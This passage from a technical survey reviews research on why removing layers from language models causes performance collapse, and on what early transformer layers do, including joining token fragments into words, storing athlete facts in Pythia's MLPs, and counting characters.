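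Much more retraining might work better. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retraining on about 94 billion tokens. It scored 13 per cent on the simple sums, compared with 58 for the original, and further fine-tuning didn't close the gap. But its developers have reported better results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions, so the loss may not be permanent.

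### Why accuracy collapses suddenly

The flat stretch and sudden drop in multiple-choice accuracy need an explanation of their own. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, propose one based on the depth at which the right answer first takes the lead. They apply the model's final normalization and unembedding to the stream after every layer, as if that layer were the last. This gives each answer option a score at each depth, and from these they compute a decision margin:

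decision margin = average of [ score of the right option − highest score of a wrong option ]

The margin was negative in the early layers. For roughly the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, the same option scored highest on almost every question. The margin then jumped above zero at the 18th of 32 layers in Llama3-8B, the 19th of 32 in Llama2-7B and the 30th of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

Shi and colleagues next removed layers one by one, recomputing block influence after each deletion to choose the next. At first they removed layers from after the jump, and accuracy held up. When they began removing layers from before the jump, the margin stayed negative all the way to the output and accuracy collapsed. Models with a late jump have fewer layers after it to remove, and they collapsed sooner. The correlation between the position of the jump and the share of layers that could be removed was −0.96, but the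 data come from only three models.

Fine-tuning partly restored the jump with 12 of Llama3-8B's 32 layers removed, but not with 13 or 14 removed.

This explains the cliff fairly well, but the unembedding is tuned to the output of the last layer. A negative margin at an early layer may therefore mean that the answer isn't there yet, or that it is there in a form the unembedding can't decode.

Deleting single layers around the jump in Llama3-8B gave a less tidy result:

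| Benchmark | Options per question | Accuracy without layer 17 | Accuracy without layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 47.4% | 71.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| MMLU | 4 | 57.0% | 64.7% |
| PIQA | 2 | 80.6% | 79.9% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| BoolQ | 2 | 81.2% | 81.0% |

In Shi and colleagues' figures, removing the 17th layer lowers performance only on the benchmarks with four options. They treat the layers just before the jump as a bottleneck for decisions in general, but the 17th layer may have the narrower role of helping the model choose among several listed answers.

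Their account also covers only multiple-choice tests. Layers after the jump may be unnecessary for choosing an answer but still necessary for working one out. For example, the 24th layer of Qwen-2.5-7B appears to be necessary for mathematics.

### Attention and MLP parts

Deleting a layer removes both its attention and its MLP, but outside the first layers most of the damage seems to come from losing the MLP. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) kept every MLP and removed up to 16 attention parts from five models with 32 or 36 layers, starting with those that changed the residual stream least.

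On eight benchmarks, removing the attention part of eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. Removing it from 12 layers lowered accuracy by at most 13 points in the Llama and Mistral models and by up to 23 in the Qwen3 models. Removing it from 16 reduced some scores to chance. Mistral 7B, for example, fell from 84 to 50 per cent on BoolQ.

Tropeano and colleagues didn't remove any MLPs, because earlier work had shown how harmful that is. They cite a 2024 experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues in which removing four MLPs from Mistral lowered its MMLU accuracy from over 60 per cent to under 30, while removing 12 attention parts left it above 60. They also cite results from He and colleagues that show a weaker contrast in Llama. Removing eight MLPs lowered Mistral's average accuracy from 70.3 to 53.4 per cent but Llama's only from 68.2 to 61.9. Removing eight attention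 parts lowered each model's accuracy by less than one point.

The first layer is an exception. Zhang's team found that removing its attention alone usually reduced the Llama 3 models to guessing. Tropeano and colleagues found that early attention sublayers in Mistral and Llama generally change the residual stream more than later ones do, while in Qwen3 only the first layer's attention clearly stands out. These comparisons use cosine scores from the intact models, so they don't measure how much damage each removal would do.

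Pruning can also change how reliable a model's confidence is, even when its accuracy stays stable. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are correct. In Mistral and Llama, calibration tended to get worse as Tropeano and colleagues removed more attention, sometimes while accuracy barely changed. The Qwen3 models were better calibrated on sentiment tests after pruning, perhaps because their confidence fell along with their accuracy.

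### Removable layers are not identical layers

If a model performs almost as well without a layer, the layer may nearly duplicate its neighbours, or later layers may make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Sun and colleagues found evidence against duplication when they replaced Llama2-7B's other middle layers with copies of the centre layer. If the layers were interchangeable, the copies should have worked about as well as the originals. Instead, scores fell quickly toward the level of random guessing as the number of copies grew, and no other change they tried did as much harm.

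The result shows that the centre layer can't replace the others, but the damage exaggerates how different they are. Skipping five layers leaves out five additions to the stream, while running five copies of one layer probably makes much the same addition five times. Sun and colleagues found that after skipping, the streams at different depths resembled one another as they usually do. With the copies, they became less similar, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Some of the harm therefore comes from repetition, which pushes the stream away from anything the later layers received in training.

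Tests that still run all the middle layers give better evidence that each of them contributes something. Running the layers in the wrong order did less harm than skipping them, and so did running them in parallel, where each layer receives the same input and the model averages their outputs.

GSM8K was the exception, with scores falling steeply when the middle layers ran in parallel. In a problem about the price of clothes, the altered Llama2-7B set up the right multiplications but miscalculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Arithmetic thus seems to need the middle layers to run in sequence more than tests of common sense do. After Sun and colleagues skipped layers in Llama2-7B, fine-tuning on science questions improved results when fewer than 30 per cent of the layers were missing, but worsened them beyond that.

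### Early and late layers on tasks that require writing

The first layer is important whichever metric is used. On written mathematics and code, deleting it gave such poor results that Shrestha and colleagues generally left that layer out of their plots. Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen and Llama could no longer write coherent text without certain layers at the very start.

The redundancy of the deeper layers depends much more on the metric. Many of them can be removed if the model only has to choose among listed answers, but a single one can be critical on tasks where the model has to work out a solution. On those tasks, the order of importance is partly reversed in Qwen-2.5-7B, which can lose some early layers with minimal effect but not the 24th of its 28.

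Removing early layers still causes a different kind of failure from removing later ones. Without its 24th layer, Qwen writes fluent solutions that are often wrong, but it can't write a solution at all without the critical layers at the start. Only a narrow contrast between early and late layers therefore holds across metrics. Every task depends on the first layer, and in some models on one or two soon after it, while the critical later layers matter for only some tasks.

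## The case that early layers are simple preprocessing

The first layer could be necessary for every task even if it only prepares the input. On this view, the early layers turn tokens into vectors that stand for whole words, and the later layers do the work that depends on what the text means. Without the first layer, the model fails at every task because the later layers don't get usable input.

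### The first layer as an extended embedding

Deleting the first layer does catastrophic damage, and Lad and colleagues conclude from this that the layer is an extension of the embedding rather than an ordinary layer. In their account, the embedding gives each token a vector in one set of coordinates, the rest of the network works in another, and the first layer converts between them. Without it, later layers can't identify the current token, and their inputs are unlike any they had in training.

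Suppose that the second layer detects animals by checking the third number in a vector, and that the embeddings of "cat" and "chair" differ only in their first two numbers. The first layer sets the third number to 1 for "cat" and leaves it at 0 for "chair". Without the first layer, the second layer can't tell the two words apart, even though their vectors still differ.

Some evidence for a change of coordinates comes from GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. In *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 post that introduced the "logit lens", nostalgebraist applied the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model. When decoded this way, the early layers' output almost never looked like the input token.

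McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) report a more direct test in *Copy Suppression*. They let the first layer of GPT-2 Small run normally, then subtracted the token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. The loss on 3,000 web documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, when it should have risen if later layers relied on the embedding itself. So in GPT-2 Small, the first layer's output effectively replaces the token embedding.

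GPT-2 may depend on its first layer partly because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. Each token's vector has to work both as an input and as the target for predicting that token, so rewriting it early is especially useful. But Pythia and Llama 2 use separate matrices, and their performance also collapses without the first layer.

Lad and colleagues go further and write that the first layer is only a function of the current token. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the first layer's attention can bring in information from earlier tokens. It could be roughly true in practice if that attention falls mostly on the current token.

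McDougall's team tested a version of this idea. They defined an "effective embedding" as the output of the first MLP when attention is removed, which depends only on the token. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which run side by side with separate weights. The team let one head in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers identify certain earlier tokens only by their effective embeddings. Its attention to those tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. The head therefore used information that the effective embedding leaves out, though nine other layers had also added to the stream by then.

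### From fragments to words

Lad and colleagues studied 16 models from five families and propose that language models process text in four stages. In the first, detokenization, early layers combine nearby tokens into representations of whole words and names. In the second, feature engineering, the model builds features of meaning, such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. In the third, prediction ensembling, many neurons jointly turn those features into candidates for the next token. In the fourth, residual sharpening, the final layers suppress unlikely candidates. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may take part in several stages.

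Models need detokenization because the fragments a tokenizer produces often mean little by themselves. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this process through Llama2-7B by splitting words that the model normally receives as one token, such as "poor", into fragments, such as "po" and "or". They scored each split by the cosine similarity, at the second-to-last layer, between the vector at the last fragment and the vector for the intact word. The split "po" + "or" scored 0.91, so the model had nearly rebuilt "poor", but "err" + "or" scored only 0.48 against "error".

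These two splits end in the same fragment, so the difference between them must come from the first one. To find where its influence arrives, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which copies an internal result from one run of a model into another. They ran "err" + "or", replaced one result at "or" with its counterpart from the run on "po" + "or", and checked how much closer the model came to "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the word took shape as follows:

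1. In the first layer, patching had no effect. The vector at "or" still held information only about "or".
2. In the second layer, attention brought in a signal from "po". Patching this one output closed 53 per cent of the gap between the failed and the successful run.
3. The second layer's MLP combined the signal with the vector for "or".
4. By the end of the third layer, the vector at "or" held enough to close at least 80 per cent of the gap.

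The evidence for the MLP's role comes from words split so that they share a first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Patching the second layer's MLP closed 53 per cent of the gap for these words, while patching its attention closed only 1 per cent.

Two checks support this account. The attention patch had about an eighth of the effect on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the signal is mostly specific to joining fragments. The patch also increased how often the failed split led to the same top prediction as the target word, from 3.5 to 27.6 per cent.

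Models can also fail to join tokens into a word. Llama2-7B handled "ad" + "vanced" almost as if it were the whole word, but after "advance" + "d" it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

The study's main weakness is that every word it tests exists as a single token, so those words would rarely have been split in the training data. Rare words and names, which are always split into several tokens, have no whole-word vector to compare with.

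Lad and colleagues found signs of the same process in attention patterns. In early layers, most attention goes to the few tokens just before the current one, and it spreads out with depth. They also compared texts that end in a word of four fragments, such as "refurbishments", with texts that don't. At the last fragment of these words, a head in Pythia 2.8B labelled layer 2, head 5 (probably in the third layer, since such labels usually count from zero) attended most strongly to the first fragment. It didn't do this in the comparison texts. The pattern shows where the head gets its information but not whether the model's output depends on it, so Busigin and Pinter's patching is better evidence that attention joins fragments.

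### How many layers the joining takes

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment on 12 models and found that attention and MLPs had the same roles, but at different depths. For seven of the models, the table gives the layer by which the stream at the last fragment closes at least 80 per cent of the gap.

| Model | Layers | Position encoding | Two fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
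| GPT-J 6B | 28 | RoPE | 2 | 6 |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | RoPE | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | RoPE | 4 | 7 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | learned | 8 | 16 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned | 8 | 18 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | learned | 11 | 15 |

The models differ in how they encode token order. RoPE and ALiBi give attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, while learned position embeddings assign a vector to each absolute position. Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with learned embeddings need several layers to identify the previous token, but they haven't tested this. The fast and slow models don't differ consistently in size, training data or tokenizer.

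These depths don't match where deleting a layer does the most damage. Pythia 6.9B does much of its joining of tokens into words in the second to fourth layers, yet Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any single layer after the first barely raised the model's loss. Other layers may take over the joining, or the average loss may hardly change because most tokens in ordinary text are already whole words. Lad and colleagues list catastrophic sensitivity to deletion as a sign of the detokenization stage, but in Pythia 6.9B only the first layer is that sensitive, which the extended embedding explains better than detokenization does.

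### Reading detokenization from the weights

Patching requires someone to choose the words to test. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* by analyzing the first layer's attention weights in GPT-2 Small without running the model. This is possible because the first layer's input is the sum of a token embedding e and a position embedding p, each read from a lookup table, while the input to any later layer depends on the whole text so far.

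Each head computes a score for how much the token at position i should attend to the token at position j. Writing the input as e + p splits the score into six terms:

score(i, j) = [ e(i) W e(j) + p(i) W p(j) + p(i) W e(j) + e(i) W p(j) ] / [ σ(i) × σ(j) ] + [ b e(j) + b p(j) ] / σ(j)

Here W and b are fixed weights of the head, and σ is the standard deviation by which the normalization step divides each input.

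The term e(i) W e(j) measures how much the identities of two tokens contribute to the attention from one to the other. Kamoda and colleagues calculated it for "iens" against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7 (of 12, numbered from 0), "sap" scored highest, which makes "sapiens", followed by "Al", which makes "Aliens". Likewise, the top three tokens for the name "Jackson" in head 7 were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

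They then checked whether each head's scores matched how often pairs of tokens occur together in web text. Their measure, AUROC, is 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the pairs' frequency and 1 if they separate the pairs perfectly. Head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 11 averaged 0.81, but four heads were below 0.5. One of these, head 1, scores earlier copies of the same token highest, which does not help join fragments.

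Of the two terms that depend only on position, p(i) W p(j) and b p(j), one rises steadily toward the current position and the other rises and falls in waves. Together they concentrate attention on the last few tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues checked this by running the model on web text, head 7 behaved much as predicted, but head 1 didn't, because token identity dominates its scores.

Of the remaining terms, b e(j) makes some tokens attract attention regardless of the current token. In head 7, these tokens tend to be rare. The two terms that mix token and position matter less.

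The analysis covers one layer of one small model, and it doesn't carry over easily to newer models, which mostly encode position differently and often have no bias b. It also doesn't explain what switches the joining off when a token is already a whole word and shouldn't be joined to the one before it. Kamoda and colleagues leave where and how the weights do this to future work.

High attention scores also don't show that the first layer completes the preprocessing. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, Busigin and Pinter found that only 2.3 per cent of the gap had closed by the end of the second layer. GPT-2 Small may close the gap in fewer layers, since it has only 12, but more likely its first layer begins a process that later layers complete.

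### Starting the analysis after the early layers

If early layers only turn tokens into words, a researcher studying how a model reasons could start after them and treat their output as the input. Nobody seems to have argued for this in print as a general rule. The closest is TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library for studying the insides of models. It explains that early layers often devote many parameters to converting tokens into "a more sensible internal format", and it urges readers to avoid thinking about tokenization in exploratory work, which in practice means choosing prompts in which every name is a single token. The tutorial doesn't recommend skipping any layers, and it adds that tokenization matters again when researchers make an analysis rigorous.

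McDougall and colleagues came closer to this view in practice, since they started their analysis of a late head from the effective embedding. The approximation was useful, but when they checked it, they found that it missed part of what the head responds to.

The same premise can also be a reason to start with the first layer. The LessWrong post *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* does so because tokens haven't yet interacted when they reach that layer, which should make it the easiest to understand.

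Skipping the preprocessing requires deciding where it ends, which differs between models. For words split into four fragments, the 80 per cent mark comes at the sixth of 32 layers in Llama2-7B but at the eighteenth of 30 in BLOOM-7B1. Starting there in BLOOM would mean ignoring more than half of its layers.

### A simple purpose with a complicated mechanism

Even if an early layer only joins fragments, how it does so may be hard to understand. In Llama2-7B, the most important head in the second layer closed 17 per cent of the gap alone, and two others closed a further 7 per cent together. Patching all three closed 39 per cent, so studying them separately would miss much of their effect. In longer words, the middle fragments also pass information along, each at its own depth. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted one of these fragments, the others partly compensated.

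How the MLP turns the signal into a word is less clear. Busigin and Pinter argue that it doesn't simply look up a stored entry, because the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength. The experiment doesn't settle this, since they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, and a vector from a lookup could produce the same smooth rise.

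Joining fragments also takes knowledge. There is no general rule for which fragments "iens" goes with, such as "sap" and "Al", so a model's weights have to store a great many such combinations. Stored associations can be hard to decode. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this in *Fact Finding* (2023) when they tried to trace factual recall to individual neurons.

A defender of the preprocessing view can reply that none of this matters if the early layers' output is easy to describe. Researchers study the layers above the embedding without first explaining each of its 50,000 vectors, and they could treat the early layers' output the same way, as a larger table of words and names. This reply works only if the output represents words and little else. If it also contains facts about those words, or the results of computations on the surrounding text, a researcher who starts from that output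 takes for granted some of what the analysis was meant to explain.

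## The case that early layers hold knowledge and computation worth interpreting

A language model can name the sport that Michael Jordan played even when the question doesn't contain the answer, so its weights must store that fact. If they store it in the early layers, those layers do more than assemble words.

### What pruning implies about stored knowledge

Gromov and colleagues pruned models partly to find out where they store knowledge. Their argument runs as follows:

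1. A model needs stored knowledge to answer MMLU questions.
2. If it answers them equally well without a certain layer, that layer's weights aren't necessary for storing this knowledge.
3. Healing doesn't teach the pruned model the missing facts.
4. Models can lose many deep layers before their accuracy drops, so the shallow layers probably hold the knowledge.

They also allow for another explanation, that current training methods make poor use of the deeper layers. Both could be true.

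"Shallow" in this argument covers far more than the early layers. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and can lose about half of them, so the knowledge could be anywhere in the 40 or so that remain. The first-generation Qwen models collapsed after losing a fifth of their layers, so their knowledge could be anywhere in the other four fifths.

The second premise is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a fact stored in two layers survives the removal of either one. MMLU tests only some of what a model knows, so part of the steady rise in loss on web text could come from losing facts that MMLU doesn't cover. The other main benchmark, BoolQ, supplies a passage from which the model can infer the answer, so it measures little of the model's stored knowledge.

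Deleting the early layers wouldn't show whether they store knowledge, because a model without its first layer fails at everything, including tasks that require no stored facts. Gromov and colleagues leave open whether knowledge is stored in shallow layers, in middle layers or throughout the network. Finding out requires tracing particular facts through a model.

### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

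Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in their *Fact Finding* project of December 2023. They gave Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and studied how it produced "basketball". Their data covered 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

Athletes' names suited the project because a single token is rarely enough to identify the person. "Adam Smith" and "Adam Driver" share a first name but have little else in common, so the model has to combine the tokens before it can recall anything about either man. For names of two tokens, the team found three stages:

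1. Attention in the first and second layers copies the first name to the position of the surname. The stream there then contains roughly the sum of the two tokens' vectors.
2. The MLPs of the third to seventh layers turn this sum into a vector that encodes the athlete's sport.
3. Attention heads in the middle and later layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

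After the seventh layer, a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates is enough to score each sport. Nanda and colleagues used weights from a single attention head in the 17th layer to identify the right sport for 86 per cent of the athletes in a filtered set. The lookup depends on the name, not on the text before it. They call the result a multi-token embedding because it does for a full name what the embedding table does for a single token.

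They could also remove most of the surrounding machinery without much effect on the answers. For the lookup itself, the model didn't need the second layer's MLP or any attention from the third layer onward. That left five MLPs with about 50,000 neurons in total. (A neuron is one of an MLP's internal units. It computes a weighted sum of the MLP's input, passes it through a non-linear function and adds a multiple of the result to the stream.)

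This evidence that early layers hold knowledge is much better than the evidence from pruning, but it applies to the third to seventh layers. The first layer helps assemble the name, and the second layer's MLP seems to help later heads recognize that the name belongs to an athlete.

Deleting any one of those layers from the larger Pythia 6.9B barely raised its loss. If that model stores its facts at similar depths, this is probably because few tokens in ordinary text depend on those facts.

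### Superposition

Nanda's team chose to study facts partly because they expected to find them in superposition, where a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by assigning each feature a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. For example, a plane has only two dimensions, but three directions 120 degrees apart can represent three sports. A unit vector along one direction has a dot product of 1 with that direction and −0.5 with each of the other two, so the sports remain distinguishable as long as only one is present at a time.

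Facts about people meet that condition well. A model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token, so the two facts can share neurons without interfering. Models also benefit from compressing facts because there are always more to learn. The team expected even Pythia 2.8B to have learned more than 50,000. But because each neuron takes part in many unrelated facts, researchers can learn little from studying one neuron alone.

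Gurnee and colleagues had already looked for superposition in real language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They studied compound words such as "social security", whose meaning isn't the sum of its parts, and found that early layers represent them with combinations of neurons that each respond to many other phrases. Nanda and colleagues take this as evidence that superposition matters when models combine tokens into concepts, but note that the work did not explain how the neurons do it. A sceptic could accept the finding and say that the neurons hold a compressed list of phrases.

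### Two attempts to explain the lookup

The third post in the *Fact Finding* series, by Google DeepMind, reports the attempt to explain the five MLPs. The lookup needs something like a logical AND, since "Michael" and "Jordan" identify the basketball player only together. A single neuron can compute one:

output = max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1)

Each name counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The output is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

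The team's simplest hypothesis, single-step detokenization, is that athletes share neurons, since one neuron per athlete would be wasteful. A neuron might respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It would then also respond to "Tim Jordan" by mistake, but such mistakes would average out because every athlete would activate a different set of neurons. Each neuron would read the name tokens directly and output everything the model stores about the person.

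If so, the five MLPs should work in parallel, without using one another's results. To test this, the team replaced what one MLP passes to another with its average over athletes. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut the connections from the third layer's MLP. This result doesn't rule out every version of the hypothesis, because the later MLPs might merely have adapted to some fixed change that the third layer's MLP makes to every name.

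The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team collected nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model predicted correctly, then disabled the neurons one at a time. A neuron's importance for one fact was almost uncorrelated with its importance for another. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

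In the most elaborate test, they measured where the AND takes place. For a neuron's average activation E, they defined:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other surname) + E(neither name)

For the AND neuron above, the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For a neuron that counts the matching names, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For the median athlete, the neurons that pass the sport directly to the later attention head created only about 23 per cent of the total excess, so earlier neurons must have done much of the combining. The team warn against relying too heavily on this figure, because it required many subjective choices, but all three tests are evidence against a single step.

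They then considered a two-step process, which they call hash and lookup, motivated by a problem with adding the two names together. Suppose that a neuron responds whenever its input scores above some threshold t, and that a full name's score is the sum of the scores of its parts. If the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both score above t, their four parts add up to more than 2t. The invented names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan consist of the same four parts, so at least one of them must also score above t, and the neuron will respond to it too.

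Hashing would solve this by first scrambling each full name into a vector, so that names with a part in common get unrelated vectors. Later layers could then match these vectors with sports. The strict form of this hypothesis predicts that the scrambling layers treat all names alike and reveal nothing about sports.

Neither prediction held. A simple classifier could already identify the sport of about half the athletes from the summed name tokens, compared with a third by guessing. Its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between the fifth and sixth layers that suggests some specialization. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, even in the second layer, before the lookup begins.

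The MLPs break up the additive structure of names, as hashing requires. The team compared the average output for two real names with the average after swapping the surnames. On a scale where 0 means the parts still add up and 1 means the swapped names look like unrelated ones, most of the MLPs scored between 0.6 and 0.7. MLPs with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4. Training seems to have strengthened the scrambling, but that doesn't show that scrambling is the MLPs' main function. The team concluded that a looser version of hash and lookup may be partly right and is very hard to falsify.

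One neuron, in the sixth layer, did have a fairly clear role. It responds more strongly to a baseball player than to another athlete about 89 per cent of the time. Holding it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its role is to amplify a baseball signal that earlier neurons produce. But it isn't specific to baseball, because on Wikipedia text it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links".

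### Whether memorized facts have steps to find

The project's fourth post, also by Google DeepMind, argues that the failure may have as much to do with the task as with the methods. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. In image recognition, by contrast, edges appear in many images and are a useful step toward recognizing objects in new ones, so researchers can look for edge detectors inside an image model. In pure memorization, the only features are ones that pick out a single example, such as "is Michael Jordan", and ones that many examples share but that don't help, such as "first name is George".

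We then have no reason to expect the network's internal steps to mean anything. Suppose one neuron pushes the answer toward basketball by 2 for Michael Jordan and by 1 for Babe Ruth, while another pushes it toward baseball by 3 for Ruth alone. The total is right for both men, but the first neuron's push for Ruth is there because the second neuron outweighs it, not because it is a step in reasoning about his sport. Each neuron is in effect a small table of names and numbers, and the network's output is the sum of these tables. This description is exact, but it only lists the entries.

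This argument is the strongest reason to think early layers can store a great deal and still offer little to explain. But it applies fully only to pure memorization, and many tasks mix memorization with rules of thumb. To form English plurals, a model can add "s" most of the time and memorize exceptions such as "children". Recalling sports facts isn't quite pure memorization either, since name tokens alone raise the classifier's accuracy from a third to a half. The rule-like part of such tasks should have meaningful features to find.

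The athlete data may also have been too small to reveal any structure. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that 1,500 facts can't tightly constrain an explanation of 50,000 neurons. They also trained small networks to memorize random labels for pairs of numbers, a task for which they could generate as much data as they liked, but found those networks no easier to interpret.

The absence of meaningful steps doesn't rule out a general account of how an MLP stores facts. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) describes how to construct an MLP that holds a chosen set of facts. For some embeddings, the construction matches the theoretical minimum, which grows as F × log F bits for F facts, and transformers can learn to use these MLPs for recall. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a simpler construction that works as a soft lookup:

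output = sum over all stored facts of [ similarity(stored key, query) × stored value ]

If the query has a similarity of 1 to the matching key and 0.1 to two others, the output is the right value plus a tenth of each wrong value, which is usually close enough.

These constructions show that an MLP can be an efficient lookup table, but not that training produces the same arrangement in Pythia. If it did, that would support the sceptics' view in one respect, because a single formula would explain the mechanism and the rest would be a list of keys and values.

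After six or seven person-months of work, Nanda's team similarly recommended treating the early MLPs as a black box that produces multi-token embeddings. They thought researchers should study what those embeddings represent and how later layers use them, but needn't work out how the MLPs compute them. The team expected most of the computation that matters for understanding a model's behaviour to happen in the middle and late layers. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results fairly negative and said they had helped turn him away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. He suggested other approaches, such as transcoders, which approximate an MLP with a set of simpler functions.

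But this recommendation is only to skip the mechanism, and researchers still have to examine the output. By the end of the seventh layer, the vector at "Jordan" encodes "plays basketball" as well as a name, and researchers who treated it as just a word would miss where the answer came from. Nanda and colleagues also concede that, without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to check whether every fact the MLPs add has been found. A partial check is to measure how much of the model's performance the known facts can account for.

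### Counting characters

Early layers also do work other than recall. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, although it receives only tokens and can't see the page. They found that the model tracks how many characters the current line contains. Attention heads in the first two layers build up this count from the lengths of the tokens, and the residual stream represents it as a position along a curve. Later heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left.

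A table of words and names can't do this, because the count depends on everything since the last line break and the model has to compute it for lines it has never encountered. This makes counting the clearest example of a computation in the first layers that has understandable steps. An analysis that starts later can treat the count as a number that later layers use, however the heads computed it, but only once somebody has found that number. A researcher who assumed that the early layers' output represented only words would have had no reason to look for it.

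### Splitting the weights into parts

Neurons and attention heads may simply be the wrong units for explaining early layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for better ones by splitting up the weights themselves. They trained a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, then wrote each of its attention and MLP weight matrices as a sum of simple parts:

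W ≈ U1 V1ᵀ + U2 V2ᵀ + U3 V3ᵀ + ...

Each part responds to one direction in its input, V, and writes along one direction in its output, U. Many different sums of parts would give the same matrix, so the method searches for one that needs as few parts as possible for each token. It must also be possible to remove the unneeded parts in any combination without changing the model's predictions. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the predictions, so the method has to count both as needed.

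In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found parts of the attention computation with recognizable roles. For example, one part responds to "it" and another to forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair, active on nearly every token and spread over several attention heads, makes tokens attend to the ones just before them. Removing the interaction between these two parts destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had a substantial amount of it, so looking at one head at a time would have missed how the layer does this. The model has only four layers, so the second is already halfway through and may not correspond to an early layer of a larger model.

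The number of parts in each layer gives a rough idea of how much there is to explain:

| Layer | Active parts | Average number needed per token | Share needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |

By this measure the first of the four layers is the most complex. It has more than four times as many active parts as the second, although the method allowed every layer the same maximum. The counts don't seem to depend on that limit, since the total number of active parts in the model hardly changed when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the maximum between half and four times its original value.

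The decomposition is only approximate. Running the model with just the parts that the method marked as needed raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. When an optimizer searched for the most harmful way to remove parts marked as unneeded, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and above 25 after 160. Some of these parts must therefore matter, at least in combination.

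The counts are also consistent with the lookup-table reading. A large table has many entries but uses few of them at a time, and a typical part of the first layer is needed for only about one token in 83, compared with one in 38 in the fourth layer. The totals don't show how much of the first layer works this way, because they combine attention and MLP weights. Finding out would require knowing what the 3,709 parts respond to. Thousands of parts that each served a few particular words would form a lookup table, whereas a part that served all plural nouns would be evidence of a general rule.

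## The case that the damage comes from fragile signals that later layers depend on

Deleting the first layer may do so much damage because it gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, however much the first layer itself stores or computes. Training tunes the later layers to the inputs they usually receive, so they may fail on off-distribution inputs (those unlike any they received in training) even if the missing layer did something trivial. Deleting an early layer could produce such inputs in two ways. Early layers may add vectors that are large compared with the stream they join, so that removing one changes the stream's direction. Or they may write a few enormous values that later layers use as a fixed reference.

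### The scale of what a layer adds

To rescale the stream before each attention and MLP part, Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm. For a vector h with d coordinates, and leaving out a learned weight on each coordinate, it is:

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / |h|

Dividing by |h| removes the length of the stream, so attention and the MLP respond only to its direction. The harm from deleting a layer should therefore depend on how much that layer would have changed the stream's direction.

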